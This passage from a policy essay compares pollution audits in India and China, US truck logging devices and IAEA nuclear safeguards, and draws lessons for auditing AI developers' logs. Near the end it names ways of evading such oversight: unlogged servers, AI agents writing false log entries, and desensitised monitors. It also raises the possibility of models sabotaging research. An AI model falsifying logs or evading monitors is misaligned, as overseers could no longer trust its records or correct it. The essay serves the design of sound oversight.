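- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeated ones earned more.

The old system turned out to be badly corrupted. The legal limit for suspended particles, a type of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported that only 7% of factories exceeded it, but the repeated measurements put the share at 59%. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit:

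| Readings between 75% and 100% of the particle limit | Auditors' reports | Repeated measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to five or six false reports per 100 readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

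Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

The trial can't show how much each part of the treatment contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize it separately. The repeated measurements may also have been a strong deterrent. If an auditor invents ten readings and each has a 20% chance of being repeated, the chance that at least one gets checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

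Duflo and colleagues followed the factories for only two years. They warn that the effect could fade if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could turn on its pollution controls for the day.

The Gujarat experiment did not involve automatic monitors, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better. It does show that "a human auditor checked it" can mean very different things. Under Gujarat's old system, companies controlled the auditors who inspected them, so the usual complaint about logs, that the inspected company controls them, applied to human audits too.

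### Logging devices in American trucks

US law has limited the working hours of long-distance truck drivers since the 1930s because tired drivers cause accidents. Drivers and their employers often broke the limits. In 2012 Congress required electronic logging devices that connect to the engine, so drivers could no longer simply write down false hours. Levinson explains in *‘Data Driven’ Review* that the requirement took partial effect in 2017 and full effect in 2019 but did not change the limits.

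The devices achieved their immediate purpose of reducing violations of the hours rules. The most serious violations fell by roughly 36% soon after the requirement began, and by more than 50% once officials enforced it strictly, according to EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019). The larger drop under strict enforcement suggests that the devices worked better when drivers expected somebody to check them.

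The main aim of requiring electronic monitoring devices in trucks was safety, but the safety results were disappointing. The Department of Transportation had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) studied the rule's effects using data from about four million roadside inspections. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, the study found that many drivers sped to cover more miles in the hours they had left, and that the rule may have contributed to an overall increase in crashes.

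A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours averaged 60 miles an hour. If the device limits the driver to 11 hours, covering the same distance requires an average of more than 65 miles an hour, and the log would accurately show that the driver had stopped on time.

Scott and colleagues explain this with *offence displacement*, the idea from criminology that when the authorities watch one kind of misconduct more closely, people may switch to another. Truckers had a strong reason to switch because many earn more when they drive further.

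The evidence on crashes is weaker than the evidence on hours. The government did not assign the devices to trucks at random, so other changes on the roads could have affected the number of crashes. The evidence therefore supports little more than "may have contributed". But better compliance clearly did not automatically bring the expected improvement in safety.

The rule also exempted trucks with engines built before 2000 from electronic logging. The logistics company Spot asks in *Effects of the ELD Mandate* whether some carriers started using older vehicles as a result.

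### Seals and cameras at nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert material from civilian nuclear programmes to weapons. It has combined automatic recording with human inspection since before AI auditors existed. Unlike most AI auditors, it installs its own instruments.

| Question | Instrument | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone opened this container? | A seal that shows signs of tampering | Verify the seal |
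| Has anyone moved material since the last visit? | Cameras and radiation detectors | Review the data and compare it with the site's declared operations |
| Is the declared amount of material there? | Measuring equipment | Check the accounts, take samples and analyse them |
| Does the plant match its declared design? | No instrument settles this alone | Inspect the plant |
| Is there an undeclared activity elsewhere? | Satellite images can give clues | Visit suspicious places |

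The cameras take still pictures. Software finds the ones with movement, and inspectors then judge whether the movement fits the site's normal work (IAEA, 2016). A picture of a crane moving a container of spent fuel could show a theft or a scheduled delivery, and the software cannot distinguish the two without information about the site's plans.

In 1998 the IAEA began sending data from some instruments directly to its headquarters. This replaced part of inspectors' on-site work, mainly confirming that nothing had happened between visits. The agency estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 days of inspection in 2010.

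The International Atomic Energy Agency remotely monitored 137 of the 1,314 facilities and other locations under safeguards and had 1,563 cameras, according to figures published by the American Nuclear Society. Its staff still carried out 3,011 verifications on site, which took 13,612 days. Between July 2021 and June 2022, their work included 2,262 inspections, 676 checks of plant designs and 140 visits under the agency's wider access rights, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

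The IAEA kept sending inspectors into the field during the pandemic, even though it had a strong reason to rely on instruments alone. Remote data helped it keep track of nuclear material while travel was difficult, but it also chartered flights, and in 2021 its inspectors spent an extra 2,136 days in the field because of quarantine.

Wider access for inspectors seems to have saved more inspection time. In the early 1990s, Iraq and North Korea were found to have undeclared nuclear activities, which better cameras at the declared sites would not have shown. The IAEA therefore negotiated the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which countries report more and inspectors can visit more places, such as research centres and uranium mines. If the agency then concludes that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it can inspect known sites less often.

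Between 1980 and 2022, after allowing for growth in the IAEA's workload, inspection days tended to fall as more countries qualified for these lighter inspections, but not as the number of remote data streams grew. This is only a correlation over about 40 years, and inspectors may have spent the time they saved on other tasks. Still, it gives little support to the idea that adding instruments automatically reduces the number of inspectors.

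The IAEA does not own the buildings in Iran where it keeps its cameras, so it has had to negotiate with Iran to service and replace them. In September 2021 its director general, Rafael Grossi, was planning another trip to Tehran to discuss how to change the cameras' memory cards (Global Issues' *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme* (2021)). Later that year, the agency needed an agreement with Iran to replace missing cameras at a workshop for centrifuge parts in Karaj (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran style nuke monitoring camera*).

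New cameras can't show what happened while the old ones were missing. Inspectors need an unbroken record, which they call *continuity of knowledge*, and Georgia Tech points out that removing a camera or breaking a seal ends it. No controlled study shows how much cheating the cameras prevent, and successful cheating would not appear in the IAEA's figures.

### What carries over to AI developers

The Chinese reform is the most encouraging precedent for logs, because the government got much better PM10 data from the same instruments. An AI developer could similarly send its logs, or at least regular hashes of them, to the auditor as events happen.

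A rule like China's minimum of 20 hours of readings a day would also be useful in AI audits. An auditor could agree with the developer in advance how much of a system's running time the logs must cover, and ask the developer to explain any shortfall. The auditor could also use software to compare records that should agree, such as a cluster's electricity use and its list of jobs, as China's system does with readings from neighbouring stations.

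People would probably try to evade such a system, as they did in Xi'an. A developer's staff could run a risky job on a server that has no logging software, or the AI agents could write false entries, as some of OpenAI's did during the Hugging Face attack. The auditor therefore needs the right to visit when the data looks odd, and preferably sometimes when it looks normal.

The Indian system could work for AI claims with a definite answer. A central fund could pay an evaluator to check whether a developer ran every required test before release, and a second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the checks. The second evaluator would need the same version of the model, so the developer would have to preserve a copy. In India the repeat visit typically came ten days after the audit, and a developer can change its model several times in that period.

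Random assignment would be harder, because evaluators are scarce and each needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors and suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better in such cases. Longer assignments would still prevent the developer from dismissing an auditor for an unwelcome report, which is the main benefit of random assignment.

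Trucking shows what can go wrong when a measurement becomes a target. If a regulator rewarded developers whose monitoring software raised few alarms about their AI agents, a developer could earn the reward by making its agents safer or by making the software less sensitive. Machines can count training compute, as they can driving hours, but people care about both mainly as signs of something else. Auditors should therefore also track results that don't come from the developer's log, such as attacks that other companies trace to its agents.

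Nuclear inspectors' experience suggests planning for interruptions in recording. A live certificate could require unbroken logging, so that a week's gap would suspend it until the auditor had retested the system. Otherwise a developer could restart the logs and keep the certificate despite the missing week.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear material is much easier to guard than model weights. Someone who steals plutonium has to take it out of its container, so an intact seal is good evidence that it is still there. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so a matching hash would confirm that nobody had altered the file, but not that nobody else had a copy. Chips are a closer parallel to nuclear material because each one can be in only one place and inspectors can count them.

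Nuclear plants change slowly enough for inspectors to compare them with their declared designs, but an AI system's configuration can drift enough within days to make an audit out of date.

The most important difference from frontier AI is in what is measured. In these other fields, someone could in principle discover that a particular reading was false. PM10 is a defined quantity, and satellites could provide independent evidence about the same air. In Gujarat, a second team could take another sample at the same outlet. Driving time is equally well defined, though it turned out to be an imperfect guide to safety.

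No instrument can directly measure a model's disposition, so there is no equivalent reading to support a claim that a model won't sabotage its developer's research. If a second evaluator tests the model and gets a different result, the first may have been careless or dishonest, or may have used different prompts or defined sabotage differently.

Paying AI evaluators for agreement could do harm. In Gujarat, the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeated measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000, which gave them a good reason to measure properly. But if AI evaluators earned more for matching a second evaluator's findings about a model's behaviour, the safest strategy would be to run the same standard tests as everyone else, because an evaluator who found a new way to make the model misbehave would lose money.
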